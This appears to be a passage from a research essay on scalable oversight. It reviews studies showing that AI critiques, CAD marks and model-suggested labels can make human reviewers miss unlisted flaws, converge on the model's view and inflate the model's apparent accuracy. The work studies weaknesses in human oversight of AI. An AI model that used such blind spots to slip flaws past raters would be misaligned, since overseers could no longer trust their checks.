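Before McAleese and colleagues added the search procedure, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Every rater who starts from such a critic gets a list with similar gaps, and McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new biases into human labels. One could test for this by comparing how often people found the inserted bugs CriticGPT missed when they had its comments and when they didn't, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

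### Do critiques help raters choose the better answer?

Both OpenAI groups tried this and got disappointing results. Saunders and colleagues first had labellers compare answers, and measured their accuracy against the combined judgement of five unassisted people. Human-written critiques improved the labellers' accuracy, but model-written ones produced only small gains that could have been due to chance. The group then switched to counting critiques because that made effects easier to detect.

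McAleese and colleagues used programming-contest problems, for which a set of tests shows whether a solution works. Contractors saw one passing and one failing solution, each with a critique, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Critiques from an early critic model of about GPT-4's size did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the setup put the critic at a disadvantage, because they had generated a great many solutions to find wrong ones that could fool a person, while the critic had only one attempt at critiquing each.

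Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily change which answer a rater prefers. If a critique points out a minor omission in both answers, the rater counts two more flaws but keeps the same preference. A critique can even lead the rater to choose the worse answer if it reports a trivial flaw in the better one and misses a serious flaw in the other.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports a small positive result. On mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, people were right 53% of the time when they judged a model's answers and 56% of the time when they judged the model's critiques of those answers instead. On a similar test with a larger model, people also became much more confident.

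Confidence isn't a good guide, though. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people knew that a model was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 participants answered two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. They were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model. If they had copied the model's answers, they would have been right 75% of the time.

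Half of the participants first read model-written arguments for both answers. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions that the model got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. In the second experiment, people checked long model-written answers by searching online, and half also received the model's guidance on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong.

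### Professional translators with a machine's list

Some of the most detailed evidence on what people do with a list of flaws comes from translation. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had professional translators mark errors in German translations and then score each one out of 100. In one version of the task, a tool based on GPT-4 had already marked suspected errors, which the translators could delete, change or add to.

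Translators working alone marked 0.45 errors per segment (typically about a sentence). With the tool's marks, they ended up with 1.63, only slightly more than the 1.51 the tool had marked by itself. The average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the marks primed the translators to see the negative side of each translation, and similar priming could have affected the ratings in the summary experiment.

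The researchers also ran something close to a test of whether translators notice flaws the tool didn't mark. In 12 of every 100 segments, they replaced a few words with nonsense that the tool left unmarked. For example, "the meeting again yesterday" became "the meeting squirrels are never". Translators who had the tool's marks highlighted the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without, so the marks don't seem to have made them less likely to notice it.

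That is encouraging, but squirrels in the middle of a sentence about a meeting are much easier to notice than a subtle mistranslation. On another measure from the same test, assisted translators did worse, scoring the damaged version lower than the intact one 76% of the time, compared with 86% for unassisted translators. The obvious mistakes may also have kept people alert, since translators accepted 84% of the tool's marks just before a damaged passage and 73% just after one.

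The tool found no errors in about a quarter of segments, and translators added none in 88% of those. Zouhar and colleagues take this as confirmation that the tool misses few errors, but it could also be that translators trusted the tool and didn't check those segments closely.

A later Google study, *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), had a different result for how much the machine contributes. It also used professional translators, who marked errors in news translations and then revised existing lists of errors without knowing whether each list was their own, another translator's or from one of two automatic systems. Translators working alone found 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems did.

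The table shows what happened to every 100 errors on the starting list. The first figure in each cell is for Chinese to English and the second for English to German.

| Starting list | Kept or changed | Added | Final number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's | 71 / 75 | 174 / 202 | 245 / 277 |
| Another translator's | 75 / 79 | 59 / 55 | 134 / 134 |
| Translator's own | 89 / 90 | 30 / 41 | 119 / 131 |

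For every 100 errors the machines listed, an unaided translator would have found about 270. Translators who started from the machine's list ended with 245 or 277, so the list made little difference to the total. The comparison is approximate because these figures are averages over individual translators. By contrast, rechecking a human's list raised the total by between a fifth and a third, even when translators rechecked their own work.

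The unchanged total has two possible explanations. Translators might have found nearly all of the machine's valid errors anyway, in which case the list replaced some of their work without making them miss other errors. Or the list might have pointed out errors they would have missed, while they overlooked a similar number that they would otherwise have found. Riley and colleagues found that, in nearly every comparison, the machine's list brought translators' marks closer to a reference made only by people, which suggests that the final lists were at least somewhat better.

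However, each translator had already marked errors in the same translations from scratch, so they could have remembered errors that the machine left out. Someone seeing the text for the first time wouldn't have this advantage.

Riley and colleagues also added fake errors to some of the human error lists. Translators left 13% of the fake errors untouched in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German. A few translators accounted for much of this. One kept 79% of the fake errors, while the median for that translator's language pair was 13.5%.

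The two studies used different marking rules and different texts, but both included English-to-German translations from the same 2023 competition and used the same GPT-4-based tool. A machine-generated list of errors more than tripled the number marked by translators who found few on their own, and barely changed it for those who found many. How much a model's critique seems to help depends heavily on how thoroughly people search without it.

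### Stronger critics

The critics in these experiments are all much weaker than the models of late 2026. A better critic should reduce the harm from suppression, because it leaves fewer flaws off the list. In the 20-flaw example, a panel of three covered fewer flaws when the critic listed 8 than when there was no list. If the critic listed 16, and raters' detection rate on the other four still fell from 0.3 to 0.1, three raters would cover 17.1 flaws with the list and 13.1 without it. Ten raters would still do slightly worse with the list, at 18.6 against 19.4. The four unlisted flaws might also be the most important.

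Recent projects often give human raters critiques from strong models without testing what the raters would have done alone. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), people reviewing mathematical proofs received a model-written review of the whole submission, along with summaries by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They were stricter than the model graders in 19% to 38% of cases, depending on the type of comparison, so they didn't simply accept what the models told them. But without a group of unaided reviewers, we can't tell which errors the summaries led people to find or miss.

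*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) came closer to comparing grading with and without model critiques, because its judges graded several hundred proofs before they saw any summaries of possible issues from OpenAI's o4-mini. Judges said the summaries made them faster and better at detecting errors. To check for bias, the researchers compared how often judges agreed with o4-mini's verdicts before and after the change. This can show whether judges moved towards the model's verdicts, but not which errors they found, since two people can both call a proof incorrect because of different errors.

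In *Counsel* (2026), people checked model-written critiques of AI agents' work. One critic's comments were entirely right about 60% of the time on data-science tasks and 58% on customer-service tasks, so raters would need to reject about 40% of them. Grading only the critic's comments doesn't show which flaws it missed.

*ExCritique* (2026) compared people using its interactive display with people using a simpler tool. In a short task, those with the interactive display found more faulty AI-written explanations. But the benefit came from the visual interface as a whole, and the study counted faulty explanations rather than the separate flaws in each.

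The largest use of a strong critic is in ordinary software development. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the successor to CriticGPT, which automatically reviews every proposed code change at OpenAI and comments on some of them. They deliberately had it report fewer bugs so that more of its comments would be correct. In their view, a comment is worth making only if this quantity is positive:

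$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

Suppose catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 15 minutes on average. One with a 15% chance loses nearly ten minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out, even though about one in seven such comments would be about a real bug. Developers then get a short list they can trust, but it omits bugs that the model only suspects.

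Developers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. To measure how many bugs the reviewer misses, Trębacz and colleagues used issues that people had already confirmed, many of them after an earlier model had pointed them out. That set excludes bugs that neither the models nor the developers noticed.

Trębacz, in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said developers were already starting to rely on the reviewer and could take its approval to mean that code was safe to deploy. She also said its comments are hard to check. More than once, she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and found only after an hour's work that it was right.

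OpenAI also tracks how often code needs a bug fix after developers merge it, and reports that this has become less common. Unlike a comprehensiveness score, this measure can include bugs that nobody noticed during review, because some eventually cause failures. But without a comparison group, it can't show how many of the remaining bugs developers would have caught if they hadn't seen the reviewer's comments.

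## Do people miss more of what the machine leaves out?

In breast screening, software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays has helped people find the cancers it marks but led them to overlook some of the cancers it misses. Detection of unmarked cancers fell by about five percentage points in the best-controlled comparison and 25 points in a harder but less rigorous one. The evidence from code review is weaker. As a group, developers who started from a GPT-4 review commented on fewer different parts of the code, but it is unclear whether each developer searched less carefully.

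Breast screening is a good place to look for whether people miss more of what the machine leaves out, because biopsies and later scans show which patients had cancer, and researchers have a record of what the software marked. They can measure separately how many marked and unmarked cancers people catch. OpenAI did not report separate results for the flaws its critiques listed and the flaws they left out.

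### Cancers without a mark

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software analyses mammograms (breast X-rays) and marks areas that might be cancer. A reader, usually a radiologist or specially trained radiographer, examines the films and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The marks are like the flaws listed in a critique, and an unmarked cancer is like a flaw the critique leaves out.

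In a British trial led by Paul Taylor, 50 readers judged 180 cases with and without a computer-aided detection (CAD) tool called R2 ImageChecker. The tool made no significant difference to the share of cancers they recalled. But it missed only about 16 of the cancers, too few to study closely how readers handle such failures. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore put together a harder set of 60 cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004). Thirty had cancer, and the software had correctly marked only ten of those.

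Twenty readers from the trial judged the new set with the software's marks. They recalled 52% of the cancers, compared with 76% in the trial. The researchers then showed the same films without marks to 19 other readers, to find out whether the cases were simply difficult.

| What the software did | Cancers | Recalled with the marks | Recalled without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
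| Marked only other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The biggest loss in detection was on films with no marks. Adding more assisted readers would have caught few more of those cancers, since at least 18 of the 20 readers missed seven of the nine.

Some of the cases were too hard. Six experienced readers looked at the films again, knowing where each cancer was, and Alberdi and colleagues concluded from their review that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible. Without those six, readers still recalled far fewer of the unmarked cancers with the software (33%) than without it (54%).

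More seriously, the researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The assisted readers also recalled fewer of the cancers that the software had marked correctly. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but over-reliance on the marks would not explain it. They recalled fewer healthy patients too, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone.

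Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap in detection could be explained by reluctance to recall patients. It distinguishes between readers' ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue and the amount of evidence they want before recalling a patient. On films without marks, assisted readers recalled 6% of healthy patients and unassisted readers recalled 12%. If the groups had differed only in how much evidence they wanted, the assisted readers would have recalled about 32% of the unmarked cancers. They recalled 21%, compared with 46% for unassisted readers. By this estimate, which pools all readers and films, reluctance accounts for a little over half of the gap.

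The software may also have caused the reluctance. All 20 assisted readers knew the tool from the trial, where most unmarked films came from healthy patients. About a third of the trial's patients had cancer, but each set of 60 cases included only one or two unmarked films that showed cancer, and six to eleven from healthy patients. An unmarked film therefore had between an 8% and a 25% chance of showing cancer. In the new set the chance was 33%, and nobody told the readers that the software would do worse. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought its marks were more useful than before.

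Raters could make the same mistake with a critic. If a critic catches nearly every bug in short Python scripts, raters learn that code it doesn't flag is usually bug-free, and they may keep assuming this when they review a type of code that the critic handles badly.

### The same readers, twice

In the original trial, each reader saw every case both with and without the marks, in random order and at least a week apart, which removes any difference between groups. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, used the trial's data to look at individual spots on the films. They copied 2,889 handwritten reports on 59 cancer cases into a database, including the places that readers had marked on a diagram. Fourteen of the cases were so obvious that every reader had recalled them both times. The other 45 cases had 82 separate signs of cancer, and the software had correctly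 marked 48 of them.

With the software, readers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to note the 48 signs it had marked correctly, and 4.7 points less likely to note the other 34. The trial had found no effect because these changes almost cancelled out, leaving an average fall of one point across all 82 signs, which was not significant.

This is the clearest evidence of suppression in the fields covered here. The effect is much smaller than the 25 points in the harder set, and the loss could be as small as 1.9 points at the 95% confidence bound. It appeared even though the trial's organisers had told readers to examine the films as usual before looking at the software's output.

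The diagrams also showed that in 13.5% of the "correct" recalls, the patient had cancer but the reader had pointed to something else on the film. This happened 196 times with the software and 196 times without it. Such recalls could also explain why, in the harder set, all 20 assisted readers missed two cancers that several unassisted readers recalled. Both cancers were among the six that were probably invisible, so the unassisted readers may have been right by luck.

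The average loss may hide large differences between readers. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the trial and found that the six most skilled readers' recall rate for the 15 most difficult cancers was 14.5 percentage points lower when they had the software. The other 44 readers' recall rate for the 45 easier cancers was 1.6 points higher with it.

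The evidence that help harmed the best raters most is fragile. It rests on about 90 decisions by six people, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. They also picked the six by their scores without the software. Some of those scores must have been partly luck, and lucky scores tend to fall the next time. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because readers' skill scores were only weakly related to the share of cancers they recalled.

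Their figures also show that the software correctly marked 82% of the easier cancers but only 27% of the difficult ones. The 44 less skilled readers, working alone, recalled 90% and 29%, so both missed most of the difficult cancers. If that holds for model critics, the flaws missing from a critic's list will mostly be ones that few raters would find, and a panel needs every rater who would notice them.

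Other evidence is more favorable to CAD. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) tested 19 radiologists on earlier mammograms of 31 patients whose cancers were found only after screening. They spotted 42% of the cancers with the software and 32% without it. They also recalled more of the healthy patients, 24% compared with 17%, so part of the gain may have come from recalling more people. The software had marked 16 of the 31 cancers, so the radiologists could have missed more of the other 15 when using it and still found more overall.

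### Searches in the laboratory

Cancer was far more common in these tests than in readers' everyday work, where fewer than 1% of mammograms show any. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

In *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) trained people who were not radiologists to look for cancers in real mammograms. Participants missed fewer cancers when software marked them correctly, but missed more when it marked the wrong place or nothing at all. The researchers call this over-reliance.

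Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, used the same method to test whether the timing of the marks matters. Twenty participants looked at 1,000 mammograms with marks visible from the start, and another 1,000 on which they gave a first answer before the marks appeared. One image in ten contained a cancer. The software marked 60% of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 20% and left 20% unmarked.

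Participants missed 29% of the cancers when the marks were there from the start and 21% when they appeared later. But the improvement came from images on which the software had marked the wrong place. For cancers without any mark, the difference was not significant. Participants answered only "present" or "absent", so someone who believed a wrong mark was counted as finding the cancer, even though it was elsewhere in the image. Kunar suspects that people trusted the late marks rather than searching again, because their second answer took about half a second on average, versus 1.3 seconds for the first. Nobody worked without the software, so the experiment can't show how many of the unmarked cancers people would have found alone.

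### Developers who start from a GPT-4 review

Reviewing code is closer to rating AI outputs than reading mammograms is, because a code reviewer has to write down each flaw, while a mammogram reader decides whether to recall the patient. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 flaws in twelve small programs, six in Java and six in Python. Most of the flaws made the code slower, harder to maintain or badly documented. Others made it do the wrong thing, such as converting numbers to base 8 when the user had asked for base 16.

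The researchers analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The developers wrote a third of the reviews without help. For another third, the code came with comments from a GPT-4 review, which the developers could keep, change or delete. For the rest, the comments covered every flaw planted in the code and nothing else. The researchers wrote these comments themselves, used ChatGPT to rephrase them and presented them as automatic, to imitate a future tool that finds everything.

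| | No review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues on the starting list | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues kept from the list | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded flaws reported (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time in minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Average confidence out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

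Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported about 50% more issues than those without help, but no more of the seeded flaws. Most of the extra issues were minor, much like the extra critiques in OpenAI's summary experiment. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues on a scale from 1 to 3. The seeded flaws averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and the other issues on GPT-4's lists averaged 1.6.

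GPT-4's reviews already included 42% of the seeded flaws on average. If developers kept all of those and ended up with 50%, they found only about eight more out of every 100 by themselves. Tufano and colleagues suspect that the list biased them, but whether eight is low depends on which flaws GPT-4 listed. Unaided developers found half of all the flaws. If GPT-4's 42 were no easier for people to find than the other 58, unaided developers would have found 29 of the 58, so the list would have prevented 21 finds. If the 42 were so easy that unaided developers found all of them, they too would have found only eight of the rest, and the list would have prevented none. The true number is probably between 0 and 21. Counting how many of the flaws missing from GPT-4's lists each group found would settle it, and the researchers have published the reviews needed to do so.

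The groups were also small. After adjusting for the program, the type of flaw and the reviewer's experience, the odds of reporting a seeded flaw were almost identical with and without GPT-4's review, but the 95% confidence interval runs from half to twice the odds. If unaided developers find 50% of the flaws, assisted developers could find anywhere from 33% to 66%. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have been too small and ask for replications.

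Developers who started from a complete list don't seem to have stopped searching when they reached the end of it, which is some evidence against suppression. Their reviews contained 9.6 issues on average. Four came from the list, so the developers must have added about 5.6 of their own. Unaided developers reported 7.7 issues, of which about two were seeded flaws, leaving about 5.7 others. The two groups therefore found about the same number of issues that were not on the list. This is a rough calculation, and nobody checked that all of these issues were real flaws.

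This group may be the best guide to what happens with current models, which find far more bugs than GPT-4 did. Even with a complete and correct list, reviewers did not save time. They averaged 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for people who wrote everything from scratch. The longer total times in both assisted groups could be due to chance, as could the slightly higher confidence.

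### Fewer places between them

Reviews that started from GPT-4's comments were also narrower in another way, because different reviewers commented more often on the same code. An assisted review covered about as many lines as an unaided one, with an adjusted estimate of five lines more and a standard error of 12. But the 24 assisted reviews together covered 371 different lines, 23% fewer than the 484 in the unaided reviews.

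Tufano and colleagues illustrate this with a Java program that converts numbers. Three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, while three reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments raised three such issues.

Some of this overlap would occur even without suppression, because when two reviewers keep the same comment, its lines count only once toward the total. The total is also noisy, because each program had only two reviews per condition on average and a single comment can cover dozens of lines. The researchers did not test whether the difference between the totals was significant. Covering fewer lines also doesn't necessarily mean finding fewer flaws, so the result is only indirect evidence about panel coverage.

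### A single comment from a colleague

An earlier experiment, *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), gave reviewers much less to start from. Each of 85 developers reviewed one of two short changes to Java code. Each change had three seeded bugs, two of the same type and one of another. A random half saw a comment, apparently from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers counted how many developers found the other two bugs.

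| Bug | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|
| First change, same type as the comment | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| First change, other type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Second change, same type as the comment | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Second change, other type | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The comment on the first change was about a missing check for an empty value, which can crash a program. Reviewers seldom look for this because they assume whoever wrote the rest of the program handled it. Once somebody had mentioned the problem, most reviewers found the second case. The comment on the second change was about a logic error, which reviewers look for anyway, and that comment made no significant difference.

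If two reviewers work independently at these rates, the chance that at least one finds the second missing check rises from 22% without the comment to 86% with it. Priming reviewers with a shared hint can therefore make them more alike and still improve the panel's coverage, provided the hint concerns something most people forget.

Spadini and colleagues also conclude that the comment did not stop people from finding the other type of bug. That may be true, but their data don't show it convincingly. In both changes, people who saw a comment found the other bug less often. Overall, 63% found it with a comment and 71% without. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 28 points worse with a comment to 11 points better. The researchers argue that the effect would be negligible even with many more participants. But in the first change, detection of an ordinary bug was 67%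 with a comment and 82% without, and I would not call that difference negligible if the comment really caused it.

### Can both results from code review be right?

The two experiments seem to disagree about whether existing comments narrow a review, but they measured different things. The clearest narrowing in the GPT-4 experiment was that reviewers differed less from one another, while Spadini and colleagues looked only at whether individuals found particular bugs. Both experiments are too small to settle whether an individual finds fewer unlisted flaws.

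If the difference is real, the number of comments is one likely cause. A reviewer given one comment still has to do almost the whole review, while a reviewer given nine already has something to submit and has to check each comment against the code before deciding whether to keep it.

How reviewers use the comments also matters. In the GPT-4 experiment, the comments were a draft of the reviewer's own answer, so a reviewer could have submitted them unchanged. In the other experiment, the comment was someone else's, and repeating it would not have counted as finding a bug.

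A third difference is what people can infer from the absence of a comment. When a tool has just produced a detailed review of a whole program, or software has left a mammogram unmarked, the result suggests that the tool checked everything it didn't flag and found it fine. A single remark from a colleague doesn't suggest this. OpenAI's critiques, which arrive as a finished list, resemble the GPT-4 review in all three respects.

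### Why people overlook unlisted flaws

The mammography results don't fit the obvious explanation well, which is satisfaction of search, where people may stop looking once they have found something. The largest loss was on films where the software had marked nothing, so it had given readers no first find. Spadini and colleagues also checked whether finding one bug made people less likely to find another. They saw no significant effect, although careful reviewers tend to find both bugs, which could have hidden an effect.

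Another possibility is that people use the help to save effort. The developers in the GPT-4 experiment did not finish sooner, which counts against simple laziness. But they spent part of their time checking comments, which can leave less time for searching even when the total stays the same. An eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, which Kunar describes, provides more direct evidence. People who knew that the software's marks would appear later looked at less of the image on their first pass than people who had no software. They hadn't seen the marks yet, so they could not have been following them.

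Anchoring and attention explain other parts of the evidence. In the British trial, a false mark made readers 12 points more likely to note a harmless spot, so the marks clearly influenced their judgement. A brightly coloured box on an X-ray also draws attention away from the rest of the image. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced such boxes with a written message beside the image that a cancer might be present. Changes to the message affected how well people detected cancers, so a machine's verdict can influence a search without marking a location.

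Distraction could be a separate problem for skilled people. Alberdi and colleagues found some evidence that the best 10 to 20% of readers did worse with the software even on signs of cancer that it had marked correctly. Over-reliance can't explain that. The researchers suggest that these readers learned to discount the software's marks because so many were false.

The explanation that best fits the unmarked films is that people treat silence as information. Often they are right to. Suppose a passage has a probability $p$ of containing a flaw, and a critic comments on a share $s$ of flawed passages and a share $f$ of sound ones. If the critic says nothing about a passage, the probability that it has a flaw is

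$$P(\text{flaw} \mid \text{no comment}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

With $p$ and $f$ both at 10%, a critic that catches 60% of flaws leaves a 4.7% chance of a flaw in each passage without a comment. A rater who is short of time has good reason to focus on the passages with comments. This becomes a problem when the critic is worse than she believes, as it was for the readers of the harder set.

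*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023) tested strong warnings about the software's failures. The warnings reduced false alarms, but they reduced missed cancers only when cancer was common. They never completely eliminated over-reliance, which suggests that mistaken beliefs about the software are not the only cause.

It is also uncertain whether people fail to see the unlisted flaw or see it and dismiss it. Alberdi and colleagues think both happened. They suggest that some readers searched unmarked films less thoroughly, and that others noticed something doubtful but were reassured because it wasn't marked. Paper reports can't distinguish the two, because a reader who looks at a spot and decides it is harmless may not record it. Similarly, a rater reading code might never read line 200 properly, or might read it, feel uneasy and assume the critic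 would have flagged any problem.

Better critics could make both problems worse for the flaws that remain. In the example above, if the critic catches 95% of flaws, a passage without a comment has only a 0.6% chance of containing a flaw. Raters have far fewer unlisted flaws to miss, but they also have even less reason to look for them, and people are bad at finding things they rarely see.

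## What happens to labels when a model suggests them first?

People accept most of the labels a model suggests, including many they would not have chosen themselves. Their labels then agree more with each other and with the model's, so both the labels and the model look more accurate. Some of the extra agreement comes from people correcting real mistakes when a task has a right answer, but when people reasonably differ, suggestions can erase the differences the labels were meant to record.

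### Themes in conversations about vaccines

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers produced more than 7,000 annotations of quotes from recorded community conversations. Two hundred quotes came from discussions in New York about vaccines during the pandemic, with 20 possible labels such as "getting back to normal". Another 200 came from conversations in Boston before a mayoral election, with 41 possible labels.

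Five people labelled each quote under each of four conditions: with no suggestions, with GPT-4's labels as text under the quote, with the same text marked as coming from AI, and with GPT-4's labels already highlighted in the answer form. The researchers repeated the unmarked text condition with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and with the Boston quotes.

People averaged 54 seconds per New York quote without help and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's labels, although the researchers had predicted that suggestions would save time. Part of the difference may come from an extra question asking people to rate the suggestions. People with suggestions mostly felt more confident and thought they understood the community better. They did no better or worse on questions that checked whether they understood the task, but those questions used quotes on which nearly everyone agreed, so they couldn't reveal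 subtler changes.

For the New York quotes, the table shows how many of GPT-4's labels people also chose. The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions.

| People who chose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling people that the labels came from AI made little difference. Highlighting them in the form produced the most unanimous choices.

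Researchers often use a majority vote to cancel out individual mistakes, but a vote can strengthen the effect of a shared suggestion. If each of five people has a 70% chance of accepting a suggested label, a majority will accept it 84% of the time.

The suggestions also changed how common different motives for getting vaccinated appeared to be among New Yorkers. Without suggestions, a majority of raters applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four quotes, making it by far the least common of three personal motives. With GPT-4's text suggestions, the count rose to 19, the same as for "getting back to normal". A health department planning a campaign could draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

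These figures cover only labels that GPT-4 suggested or that became more common, so they can't show whether the suggestions also made annotators use other labels less. The annotations that Schroeder and colleagues released could be used to check this.

### Experts with a list of topics

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) studied a more open-ended task. Four policy experts read interviews about AI policy in India and listed the topics they found. Two of them received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4, and the other two worked without one.

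The experts without GPT-4's list of topics found 14 and 21 topics, with eight in common, and their combined list had 27. Those with the list found 14 and 12, and agreed on a combined list of only 12. The experts with the list mostly grouped or removed GPT-4's topics, which were broader than the ones people came up with alone, and rarely added their own.

The assisted list was narrower, but comparing its 12 topics with the other pair's 27 exaggerates the difference. Before merging their lists, the two assisted experts had 20 different topics between them, six of which they shared. At that stage both pairs had a Jaccard overlap of about 30%, and the assisted pair covered about a quarter fewer topics. Each expert worked on an assigned interview, so the interviews may also have differed. Some of the 27 topics were probably too fine-grained, since all four experts later settled on a list of 20.

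Five of those 20 topics are better evidence of a loss, because the unaided pair considered them important and GPT-4's list did not cover them in any form. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping although it came up only occasionally. Another, civil society advocacy, applied to about 16% of the material. If all four experts had started from GPT-4's list, they might never have discussed these topics.

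In a second stage, each expert assigned topics from the final list to the paragraphs of two new interviews, one with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. With suggestions, average speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute. Among the three experts with usable timings, one worked 18% faster and another almost four times as fast. Agreement with GPT-4 rose from 0.44 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

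### Why the model's score rises

Both groups of researchers then scored GPT-4 against labels that people had made with its help. Schroeder and colleagues used F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing labels. GPT-4's labels averaged 0.47 against the unaided majority, but the same labels averaged 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's average likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. For "health education and support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

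A small example shows how this happens. Suppose people working alone apply a label to 20 quotes, and a model also applies it to 20, but only 10 of these are the same. F1 is twice the number of shared labels divided by the sum of the two totals:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 10}{20 + 20} = 0.50$$

Now people see the model's labels first. They keep their own 20 and accept six of the ten others that the model suggests. The reference set then has 26 labels, of which the model shares 16:

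$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 16}{20 + 26} \approx 0.70$$

If the suggestions also lead people to overlook four of the ten quotes that they would have labelled but the model missed, the reference set shrinks to 22. The model's score rises again, to 0.76, because people no longer record those four misses.

The first rise might be genuine. If people had overlooked six quotes that deserved the label, then 0.70 is the model's true score and 0.50 was too low. But 0.50 was right if the six labels are wrong, and we can't tell which is the case from the scores alone. Schroeder and colleagues' results are similarly ambiguous. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (0.62) than either did with the unaided majority, which could mean that both read the quotes more accurately than crowdworkers or that both misunderstood the labels in the same way.

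*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes a related circularity, in which developers build or train a search system using signals from the same model that later evaluates it. It proposes using human annotators as an independent check. That works only if the annotators haven't seen the model's labels.

### The same problem in grammar

Linguists faced this question long before chatbots. To train and test parsers, programs that analyse the grammar of a sentence, they need large collections of sentences with every word correctly labelled. Since the Penn Treebank project of the early 1990s, many teams have had a program label the words first and people correct the result. The Penn Treebank team concluded that this was faster, more consistent and more accurate than labelling from scratch.

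Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested the practice on 360 sentences by learners of English. They made three reference versions of each sentence. For one, a trained annotator labelled the words from scratch and a second person corrected the labels. For the other two, people corrected a parser's output, from Turbo in one version and RBG in the other. The people making corrections didn't know where the starting labels had come from.

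The researchers then scored both parsers against all three versions. The table gives the percentage of words for which each parser got both the grammatical link and its label right.

| Starting point of the reference labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's labels | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The two parsers scored equally well against reference labels that people had made themselves, but each beat the other by several points when the labels were corrected versions of its own output. Each also gained two or three points when the labels were corrected versions of the other's output, because the parsers shared some mistakes that people didn't correct. Using one model to suggest labels and testing another company's model therefore reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

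Unlike Schroeder and colleagues, Berzak and colleagues could check which labels were better. Where the versions differed, a fifth annotator judged them without knowing the source of any label. These judges preferred the version that people had made from scratch in 57% to 64% of cases, depending on the parser and the type of label. The preference was strongest, at 74% to 85%, where a corrector had accepted a label that only one parser proposed. Where both parsers had made the same choice, the judges were nearly evenly split. The comparison somewhat favours the human version, since two people worked on it and only one worked on each of the others.

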